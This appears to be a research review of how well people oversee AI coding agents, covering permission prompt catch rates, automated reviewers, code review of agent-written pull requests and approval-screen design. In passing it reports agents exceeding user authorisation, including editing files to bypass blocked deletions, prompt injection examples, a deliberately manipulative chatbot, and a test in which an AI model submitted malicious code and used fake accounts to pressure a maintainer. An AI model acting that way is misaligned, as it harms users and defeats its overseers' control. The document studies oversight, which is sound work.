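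The gap between the browsers could come from their users as well as their warnings. To separate the two, in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues showed randomly chosen Chrome users a copy of Firefox's identity warning. These users clicked through 56.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for Chrome's own warning. The Firefox copy required an extra click, but 98% of those who made the first click also made the second. Felt and colleagues think the lower rate came from the text, the layout or the choice of default button. Pictures of a policeman or a criminal staring at the user made little or no difference.

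A browser shows these warnings when it has some reason to suspect a problem, but an agent that asks before every command shows the same kind of prompt for a harmless command as for a disastrous one. Coding agent users also tend to have technical skills, which may not help. Linux users clicked through 35% of Firefox's password-theft warnings, compared with 9% of Windows users. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may be more willing to take risks, though the pattern didn't hold for every warning.

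### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic published the largest test of permission prompts in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

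Testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had to pass both the reviewer and the tester, they would have caught 943, or 89.6%. The testers would have added very little because they refused only 5% of the commands that the reviewer missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The commands it missed were probably less obviously dangerous, which would have made them harder for people to spot too.

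Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline looks like habituation, but testers who click quickly may also get through more prompts and so make up more of the group that reached 50. Placing the dangerous command at random would help rule this out, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor did so.

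Fatigue during the session can explain only a small part of why the testers missed so many commands. If they had kept up their early rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 and still missed 874. Most of them may have arrived with a habit of approving, as the users of the privacy tool seem to have done, or may not have understood the command, and a rest after every 20 prompts would not fix either problem.

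### Whether people would do better on their own code

The testers had little to lose. A developer who sees a command that would wipe their own project has a much stronger reason to stop, and earlier research suggests that people are more cautious when they have something at risk. In one laboratory study that Akhawe and Felt review, 36% of people who logged in to a bank with their own details clicked through a warning, compared with 53% of all participants, some of whom were role-playing with fake passwords. In another, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

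If 40% of the 910 testers who approved the command would have refused it on their own machines, the catch rate would rise from 13.6% to 48%. People would still miss about half of the clearly dangerous commands.

Other features of the study may have helped the testers catch more than ordinary users would. They knew that someone was watching, and nobody was waiting for them to ship a product. The command was also clearly dangerous, whereas deleting "stale logs" looks like routine maintenance. The catch rate in ordinary use could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%, and it probably varies a lot with the command.

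Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study in the post announcing that the automated reviewer would become the default, where it also reported that teams using the reviewer produce about 25% more pull requests. The post doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were or whether the reviewer handles commands of that kind especially well. An independent replication would help for these reasons, though small design choices are unlikely to account for a gap of 75 percentage points.

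### What the comparison leaves out

Anthropic gives no false refusal rates for the comparison. A reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so the 89% is impressive only if the reviewer also allowed safe commands.

An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, provides some of the missing data. In a test on 10,000 actions from its employees' everyday work, the reviewer, as it was then, wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. Users in general refuse about 3% of permission prompts, and since most prompts are harmless, their false refusal rate can't be much higher than that. So neither people nor the reviewer seem to refuse many harmless actions in routine work.

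In the earlier post, Anthropic also reported testing the reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. The reviewer missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic called the switch to the reviewer "arguably a regression" for people who carefully check each action before approving it.

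In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested the reviewer in April on requests that were vague in this way. The user's aim was clear, but the request left open which items it covered, how far the effects could spread or how much risk was acceptable. Agents took 253 actions that changed something, and the reviewer let through 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

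Part of the reason was that 37% of the actions were edits to files inside the project, which the reviewer didn't check. An agent that couldn't find the usual command for deleting something often edited a file to get the same result. But even among the 160 actions the reviewer did examine, it missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones.

Anthropic has strengthened the reviewer since then, so these figures may be out of date. They still show how much a catch rate depends on the kind of request. Ji and colleagues didn't test people on the same actions, so nobody knows whether an attentive employee would have done better. Someone who knew what the user meant would at least have had an advantage.

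On his blog the day after Anthropic's announcement, the programmer Simon Willison accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't keep them safe. But he noted that the reviewer still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. For example, a software package's instructions could tell the agent to download some files with a particular tool before running the tests, and that tool could secretly steal data. He would rather run agents where they can't reach anything that could do harm.

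The test behind those claims provides little evidence about the reviewer. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm that Anthropic commissioned, made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of several Claude models with the reviewer on, and none succeeded. But with no reviewer and no permission prompts, the attacks still succeeded less than 0.1% of the time on average, so the models resisted almost all of them without the reviewer.

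*Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri's poster for the DEF CON security conference, proposes a fairer way to test people at permission prompts, by counting both how often they catch bad requests and how often they flag clean ones. The bad requests include hidden changes to settings, side effects the agent doesn't mention, and misleading summaries. The poster gives no results yet.

### What users do with real prompts

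Anthropic's usage data suggest that many people have stopped answering prompts. In June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules let any program in a language such as Python run, which in practice permits almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

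People approve 97% of the permission prompts they do see, but reject 39% of plans. Anthropic contrasts the two rates and suggests that people scrutinise plans more closely.

They may well do so, but plans also give people more to disagree with. An employee could reject the storage agent's plan because it threatens records the company needs, 180 days would be a better threshold, or it reminded them of something else they want done. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and describe planning with the agent as itself a form of oversight. Sending a plan back is a normal part of that work, whereas refusing a single command usually means something has gone wrong. So neither the 39% nor the 3% measures how often people catch harmful actions.

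In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites in four ways. When supervision centred on a plan, agents took fewer problematic actions, but people didn't get correspondingly better at stopping the ones that still occurred. Approving a plan may therefore help mainly by making problematic actions less frequent, and the person who approved it could still miss one later.

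Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. The figure was 2.4% for sessions with the automated reviewer.

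Unlike the experiment, this evidence comes from people's own projects, but the sessions were not randomly assigned. The reviewer was still optional, so people who chose it may have worked on different tasks or set up their systems more carefully. In some manual sessions, a standing rule may have allowed the harmful action without showing a prompt.

The percentages also depend on how many minor cases the safety systems flagged. Suppose each group had 63 sessions with serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 sessions with the reviewer, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Figures for all sessions, flagged or not, would show whether serious harm was less common with the reviewer.

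### When the prompt doesn't show the harm

Anthropic's testers could have caught the dangerous command by reading it, but a permission prompt often doesn't contain enough information to reveal the harm. The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that look harmful on the screen, multiplied by the share of those that people notice, plus the share they refuse by luck. Leaving out lucky refusals, if half of the harmful requests look harmful and people notice half of those, they catch a quarter. If they noticed every request that looked harmful, they would still catch only half.

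The 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed cover 13 agent products and include examples of both failures. The team collected them from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from developers' problem reports on GitHub, but also from social media, forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. Of these reports, 158 described confirmed harm by the agent, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing any damage. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to define their categories, then had an agent label the whole set and reviewed its work.

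Human review played a part in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking, so the user was never asked to approve the harmful action. In 31, a prompt appeared but gave too little information. Some reports fall into both groups.

A permission prompt can be uninformative because the command it shows is too long or too short. Zhong and colleagues show a long prompt from Codex for replacing a single word in a file. It contained a chain of commands that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched for the result, and it included an option to stop being asked about one of those commands in future. A short command such as "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation, but it runs whatever code the script contains.

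Users can also miss the harm after the command has run. In the reports that showed when the user noticed, 83% of users noticed at once, 10% later and 8% never. Most of the cases that users never noticed were thefts of passwords and keys that security researchers reported. Users who never learn that they approved something harmful have no reason to read the next prompt more carefully.

Restrictions can also lead people to remove a safeguard. One user turned off Cursor's protection against deletion so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. We can't tell from these reports how often prompts work, because people rarely post about a bad command they refused.

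People can miss faults even when they slow down and look at the work. In the main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), researchers tracked where 36 people looked as they did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes subtly wrong. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran only general checks that couldn't have exposed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

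An attacker who controls the agent can make the harm even harder to see. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did everyday and professional tasks with an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. For example, the agent might favour one job candidate because of a hidden note in a CV, or leak private information in an email. The large majority of participants noticed nothing unusual, and those with technical expertise did no better than the rest. The researchers asked what participants had noticed, not whether they would have refused a particular action, so the result isn't a catch rate for permission prompts.

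Alerts that interrupted the work helped more than a notice at the start. But some people who missed the attack trusted the system more after seeing a warning, because they took it as a sign that someone was protecting them. The alerts helped most when the agent's output was easy to check, as with a cover letter, and much less when people had to check travel options or emails. An alert about the log deletion might make the employee stop, but they would still need a quick way to find out whether anyone needs the logs.

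## Do reviewers still examine code that an agent wrote?

Suppose the storage agent submits its clean-up script as a pull request instead of asking to run a command. A colleague can read the whole change, try it out and ask who needs the logs, without holding up the agent. The review also leaves more evidence than a permission prompt, because sites such as GitHub record who approved a pull request and what they wrote about it.

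### What code review was for

Programmers reviewed each other's code long before agents existed. Early code inspections were formal meetings where everyone had a set role. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the lighter process that replaced them. A programmer submits a pull request, colleagues comment on particular lines, and the programmer revises the code until someone accepts or rejects it. Teams hope to catch defects this way, spread knowledge and share responsibility for the code.

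In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied code review at Microsoft. People there said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but the reviews dealt with defects less than expected and did more to spread knowledge and suggest other solutions. In *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015), Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, also drawing on experience at Microsoft, argued that reviews often miss the functional faults that should block a change.

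Reviewing may still have improved quality. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites research in which participation in reviews predicted fewer defects after release, though careful teams may simply review more and release fewer defects. It also cites Bacchelli and Bird's finding that understanding the change is the hardest part of a review. A person who writes code usually understands it, but if an agent wrote the storage script and the reviewer only skims it, perhaps nobody at the company understands it.

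### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company that gave its developers AI coding tools without spending limits. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company roughly reached its goal after ten months, by which time it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

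Compared with early 2025, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests and 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer, which He and colleagues call substantive review, fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that an AI reviewer looked at rose from about 19% to 84%.

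The other human reviews were silent approvals, which had no comment. These stayed at about half of all pull requests, but as the total grew, the median reviewer gave roughly twice as many each month. The table combines the shares with the growth in volume, showing 310 pull requests at the end for every 100 at the start.

| Human review | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
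| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

On these rough figures, the number of pull requests that received a human comment rose by two thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. This fits the finding that the median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month. People apparently kept commenting at the same pace, and either approved the extra work without comment or didn't review it.

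Some of the fall in human review may have been sensible, if many of the new pull requests were too low-risk to be worth a careful review. Individual reviewers' choices also don't explain all of it, because late in the period the company began to send pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

### Longer reviews and steady revert rates

Other results from the same company suggest that reviewers weren't simply rubber-stamping AI-authored code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the goal was in place, those labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging and drew about 9% more human comments. They were no less likely to get a human review. They went through about the same number of review rounds, so the delay doesn't seem to come from repeated rework.

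However, this comparison can't detect a general decline in attention. If reviewers became hastier with every pull request in a given month, the gap between the two kinds would stay the same. The 20% also refers to elapsed time, which includes hours when nobody is looking at the code. And since the company attached the labels itself, AI-authored changes may have been harder to review in ways an adjustment for size doesn't capture.

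Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. If hasty reviews had let through many more serious faults, that share should have risen, so the fall is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

It is much weaker evidence that reviewers were catching faults. A revert happens only if someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of writing a fix. An undiscovered security hole won't lead to one. In the storage case, a revert would remove the clean-up script but wouldn't bring back the logs.

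Even when the share stays steady, the number can grow. He and colleagues estimate that at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, developers made 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Bug fixes grew faster, to 2.6 times their earlier number. The researchers didn't have the company's records of reported bugs, so they couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code.

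They looked for a link by checking what authors did in the week after merging a pull request. After merging an AI-authored one, the author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix for the same project, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. These authors seem to have been busier in general, with little sign of extra repair work. But the check leaves out fixes by colleagues, who might well be the ones to repair a fault in the storage script.

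The history of code review suggests another reason to be cautious about revert rates. If reviewers never caught many functional faults, a company could cut back on human review without much effect on its revert rate. It might still lose some of the shared knowledge that reviews used to spread, which the revert rate doesn't measure.

### Why the open-source counts disagree

Open-source projects publish their pull requests, so researchers can count reviews across thousands of them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 agent-written pull requests from projects with at least 100 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by other agents, and 16% had some human participation. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments. Of the comments people wrote, 28% were instructions to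 an agent, such as to fix a failed check.

In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones, which suggests they were not neglecting agents' work in particular. But among reviewed pull requests, people did all the reviewing for only 8% of the agent-written ones, compared with 25% of the human-written ones.

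*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) started from the same public dataset, AIDev, and reached a very different result. Among merged pull requests that were written with AI and opened by a person, 79% had received no feedback from anyone except the author and AI bots, compared with 20% of those written without AI.

Part of the conflict comes from who counts as the author. Some agents open pull requests through their own bot accounts, while others work through the user's account. Gao and colleagues separated the two groups and found that almost every merged pull request from a bot account had received human feedback. In the storage case, the employee's comments would count as feedback from someone else if the agent had submitted the script itself, but as the author talking about their own work if the employee had submitted it.

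The studies also define review differently. Duma and colleagues treat every pull request without comments as unreviewed, which hides silent approvals, whereas Gao and colleagues count reviews as well as comments. Even for human-written code, one study found human involvement in 31% of pull requests and the other in 80%, so agents can't explain much of the gap. If He and colleagues had ignored silent approvals, their initial figure for human review at their company would have been about 39% instead of 89%.

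Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) encountered the first problem in a different collection of pull requests, described in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. For 40.1% of the agent-written ones, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had assigned the agent the work. If that developer counts as an independent reviewer, agents' code gets more independent review than human code; otherwise it gets less. Neither choice is obviously wrong. The employee who asked for lower storage costs can judge whether the script does what they wanted, but doesn't add a second person's knowledge of who uses the logs.

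The same analysis found that human review became more common over time. More than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, compared with about 14% by early 2026, the same share as for human-written ones. At the company that He and colleagues studied, however, the share rose from 11% to 32%. Open-source maintainers may have become warier of agents while the company, which had an output target, looked for ways to speed up. Agarwal and colleagues also mention a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. A project could therefore start reviewing all its agents' work while each reviewer pays less attention to it.

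### Review in AI developers' own projects

Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing whether researchers understand the AI-written work they are responsible for. They measured review rates in the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI, counting a pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks of submission. The rate stayed at about 80% from early 2024 to mid-2026 for pull requests without detectable AI use, and was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use.

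The gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. Suppose nine developers each submit ten pull requests, half of them written with AI, and colleagues review 80% of both kinds. A tenth developer submits 100, all written with AI, and colleagues review 60% of them. The review rate for AI-written code is 66% if every pull request counts equally, but 78% if every developer does, which is close to the 80% for other code. A few prolific contributors probably produced most of the gap in the real data, too.

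The 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter, usually with automation, had the lowest review rate. It fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to about 40% among projects active throughout. The researchers selected these accounts by volume, regardless of signs of AI use, so the amount of output may matter more than whether an AI wrote the code.

By mid-2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. But the typical regular contributor was also submitting almost three times as much code, so reviewers may have been writing about as many comments as before and spreading them over more lines, much like the reviewers at the company with the output target.

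None of these counts shows how closely anyone read the code. A reviewer can study a script for an hour, find nothing wrong and approve it without comment, or discuss it with the author in person. Written comments don't prove attention either, since Duma and colleagues count "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review. A maintainer who ignores a worthless pull request has in effect refused it, but this looks like neglect in the record.

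### What reviewers say they do

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Most had reviewed more than 20 written by AI. The table shows their answers on what most often convinces them to approve a pull request and what they typically do if they can't verify part of a change in time.

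| | Human-written code | AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Convinced by tests of the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Convinced by reasoning through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would approve and note the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Would block the change until the doubt is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |

These reviewers say they ask more of AI-written code. Their doubts about tests are reasonable, because an agent may have written both the code and the tests from the same misunderstanding. If the storage agent treats old logs as unneeded, it won't write a test that fails when the script deletes logs from an open dispute. In answer to an open question, 40% of those who found AI-written code harder to approve mentioned missing knowledge of the project or its field.

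But the standards people report in a survey may differ from what they do when they're busy. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in the summer of 2026. Of those who answered the question, 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. 47% said this happened more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 19% said it happened less often. Many also felt pressure to review faster, and one interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs". Only about 9% of those invited took part, and developers who are unhappy with reviewing may have been more likely to answer.

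The two surveys are compatible. Reviewers may well hold AI-written code to a higher standard and still lack the time to apply it.

Some reviewers have also changed what they look for. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% said their reviews now focus more on things like design and intent, and 56% said they spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem. For the storage script, the best question a reviewer could ask is whether to delete customer logs at all. However, a reviewer who concentrates on the overall purpose may miss a fault in the details. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken the way almost everyone viewed their mail. The team realised this only after merging it.

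Most respondents thought using AI had made their reviews better and faster, but those who used it for reviews found it no easier to keep up with the number of pull requests. They may have started using it because they were already struggling.

Reviewers also choose which pull requests to spend time on. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), practitioners said they are more willing to review AI-written code if the change is limited in scope, comes with a reason for making it and evidence that it works, and has a person who will answer questions and maintain it. When these are missing, the reviewer has to do work the author would normally do.

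### How many faults reviewers find

The best way to find out whether reviewers still examine agents' code is to plant faults in it and count how many they catch. A few experiments have done something similar. In *Looks Fine to Me*, some people missed hidden defects in a coding agent's output, but they were using the agent for a task rather than reviewing a colleague's pull request.

Rahman and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Singh and colleagues (2026), in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. Telling them that an AI or a human had written the revision made no clear difference. They accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

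This suggests agents could weaken code review without making reviewers any more trusting. At the company with the output target, the median AI-authored pull request changed 66 lines, compared with 41 for other pull requests. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 60% of respondents said overly large changes had become more common, while 13% said they had become rarer. A longer change isn't necessarily more complex, but it usually gives the reviewer more to understand.

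The evidence on comments, delays and reverts doesn't show what share of faults reviewers catch. To measure that, researchers would have to plant the same faults in agent-written and human-written code and mix both into the pull requests reviewers ordinarily handle. They would also have to vary the workload, because a reviewer who catches most faults in five pull requests a week may catch a much smaller share in ten.

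Some agent-written code may also be deliberately harmful. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. One case can't show how often reviewers would stop such an attempt, but the fake accounts suggest a weakness in how reviewers decide whom to trust. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 57.5% of practitioners said that the expertise of the person directing the AI affects their initial trust in its code. Maintainers who rely on that person's expertise need some way to know that the person is real.

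## What should an approval screen show, and what should it ask of the approver?

A person answering a permission prompt often has little information beyond what the screen shows, whereas a person reviewing a pull request can open the code and run it. A company can put more facts on the approval screen, or make approvers do something before they can click "Approve". Researchers have tested both approaches, though mostly in settings without AI agents.

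### A request that looks harmless

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, the November 2026 study of redesigned approval screens, begins with an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. To see the problem, the approver would have to connect the file with an earlier step and with the user's original instruction.

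The researchers call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. In the storage case, a request to empty a folder called "temp" would look routine, but it would be a cumulative violation if the agent had moved protected customer logs there an hour earlier.

### Four versions of the screen

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four screens. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions.

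The plainest screen showed a short description of the action. The next added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full chronological log of the agent's steps. The last organised the same facts as the third around the action's consequence. For the invoices, it showed that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that the agent would send it to the auditor.

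| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Sound requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

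People caught 45.0% of harmful requests with the first screen and 75.8% with the last. Most of that gain came from giving them facts they had lacked. The benefit of organising the facts is much less certain. After adjustment, people approved harmful requests 7.9 percentage points less often with the last screen than with the full log, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points less to 3.8 points more. They also decided about five seconds faster, though the interval for that difference only just excludes zero.

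With the fuller screens, the false refusal rate rose from 8.3% to 14.2%, and people rated the work as considerably more demanding. These drawbacks look small when half of all requests are harmful, but harmful requests are probably much rarer in practice. If 10 requests in 1,000 were harmful and people behaved as they did in the study, replacing the plainest screen with the last one would stop about three more harmful requests, but people would also refuse about 58 more sound ones and spend nearly five more hours on the task. That might be worth it for deletions of customer data, but hardly for routine commands.

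People would probably behave differently if harmful requests were rare, because someone who sees one in a hundred prompts has less reason to stay alert than someone who sees one in every two. The researchers expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare. They also call their analysis exploratory because they didn't register it in advance. Professional reviewers may respond differently from volunteers.

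### Where the facts on the screen come from

The consequence screen follows four design principles. It repeats the user's restriction word for word, so the approver doesn't have to remember it. It names the exact tool, file and recipient, and the system checks again if any of these change after the review. It combines the pending action and the relevant earlier steps into one statement of what will happen. It links each claim to recorded events that the approver can open, and marks any missing evidence.

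The screen doesn't show whether the action breaks the user's rule. If it did, approvers might defer to that verdict, and the researchers couldn't compare the two screens fairly.

The facts on the approval screen come from a separate program that records the agent's tool calls and their effects. The program ignores the agent's description of its work, because instructions hidden in a supplier's note can influence what the agent writes as well as what it does. This avoids the weakness of the Magentic-UI display, where ticks based on the agent's account may have made people more confident about errors they missed. The program also tracks where files come from, and traces a file built from several sources to all of them.

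Approvers then have to trust the recording program instead. In a test on scripted cases, the program recognised 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported too little evidence in six. It wrongly flagged five of 120 sound actions. With access to only part of the agent's activity, it recognised 64% of the cumulative violations. In the separate study with volunteers, every statement about consequences was correct. The researchers recommend testing whether people notice when a statement is wrong, since a confident summary could itself cause automation bias.

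The single statement also didn't help people catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests with the consequence screen and 7 of 30 with the full log. These samples are small, but one sentence may be too short to explain how a file passed through several others.

Some violations don't need to reach the screen. When the program could block actions by itself, including those it lacked the evidence to judge, one agent carried out harmful actions in 6 of 120 simulated attacks instead of 52. The agent completed 100 of 120 sound tasks instead of 104. The researchers suggest sending people the cases the program can't decide and telling them what evidence is missing.

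### Making people think first

Better information on the screen helps only if approvers read it. Cognitive forcing functions are features, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause, that interrupt quick decisions so that people think.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 online workers in the United States. Participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The forcing designs made participants click to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient when the AI was wrong.

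| | Followed the AI | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the suggestion immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Used a forcing design | 48% | 27% |
| Had no AI | – | 49% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people who had never seen the AI's suggestion still did much better. Across all questions, the forcing designs brought no detectable gain (57% correct, compared with 56%). Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. Forcing, like having the veterinary radiologists judge first, therefore makes most sense where accepting a bad request does far more harm than refusing a good one.

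Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so the experiment can't show whether a delay works as well as judging first. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones. Across all the designs with AI, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chose its approval screen by user preference could easily pick the less effective one.

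People who enjoy demanding mental work seemed to gain more. When the AI was wrong, their share of fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could have been due to chance. The two groups gained about equally when they only had to identify the ingredient.

Later results are mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which explanations with guided reflection made people rely less on wrong advice and predict diabetes more accurately. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a case in which forcing did not correct for a biased AI in decisions about mental health emergencies.

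*AI Watchdog* also reports an experiment on making people write something before they continue. 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to manipulate them, for instance by describing one hotel more warmly than a cheaper, better-rated one. Without a warning, people went along with the manipulation 71.7% of the time. When a cartoon dog barked and named the suspected trick, this fell to 53.7%. A group that had to write a reply to the dog before continuing did not differ significantly from the group that had no warning.

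With only 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a small benefit from writing. The researchers suggest that writing the reply may have used up attention people needed for the chatbot's message, though they didn't measure this. An approver who must give a reason for every approval could also just type "looks fine".

Asking the approver a more specific question might work better. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

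People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and people who considered what might happen accepted the most. Only the difference between these two groups was significant, so the experiment doesn't show that either question was better than none. In separate interviews, people found the question about what might happen more helpful, although it had the worse results.

When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, they got the opposite result, estimating that the assumptions question roughly halved the odds of a correct judgement. But the adjusted results reverse the order of all four groups. They also show people judging faulty plans more accurately than sound ones, while the raw results show the opposite. This would happen if the analysis had counted wrong judgements as right. The assumptions question may therefore be better than the adjusted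 results suggest, but someone would need to check the data.

### Pauses and typing in hospitals

The largest tests of such measures come from hospitals, where doctors sometimes enter an order for the wrong patient. These mistakes are rare, as harmful requests are in most companies.

*Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) studied five emergency departments where staff had to wait 2.5 seconds and then confirm the patient's identity at the start of each ordering session. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 according to NEJM Journal Watch. The rate was still 24.8% lower after two years, so people evidently didn't learn to ignore the dialog completely. The dialog took them 4.2 seconds on average, or about two minutes per shift, which added up to 1.5 hours of doctors' time for each error prevented.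 The study wasn't randomised, and it can't separate the effect of the delay from that of the confirmation.

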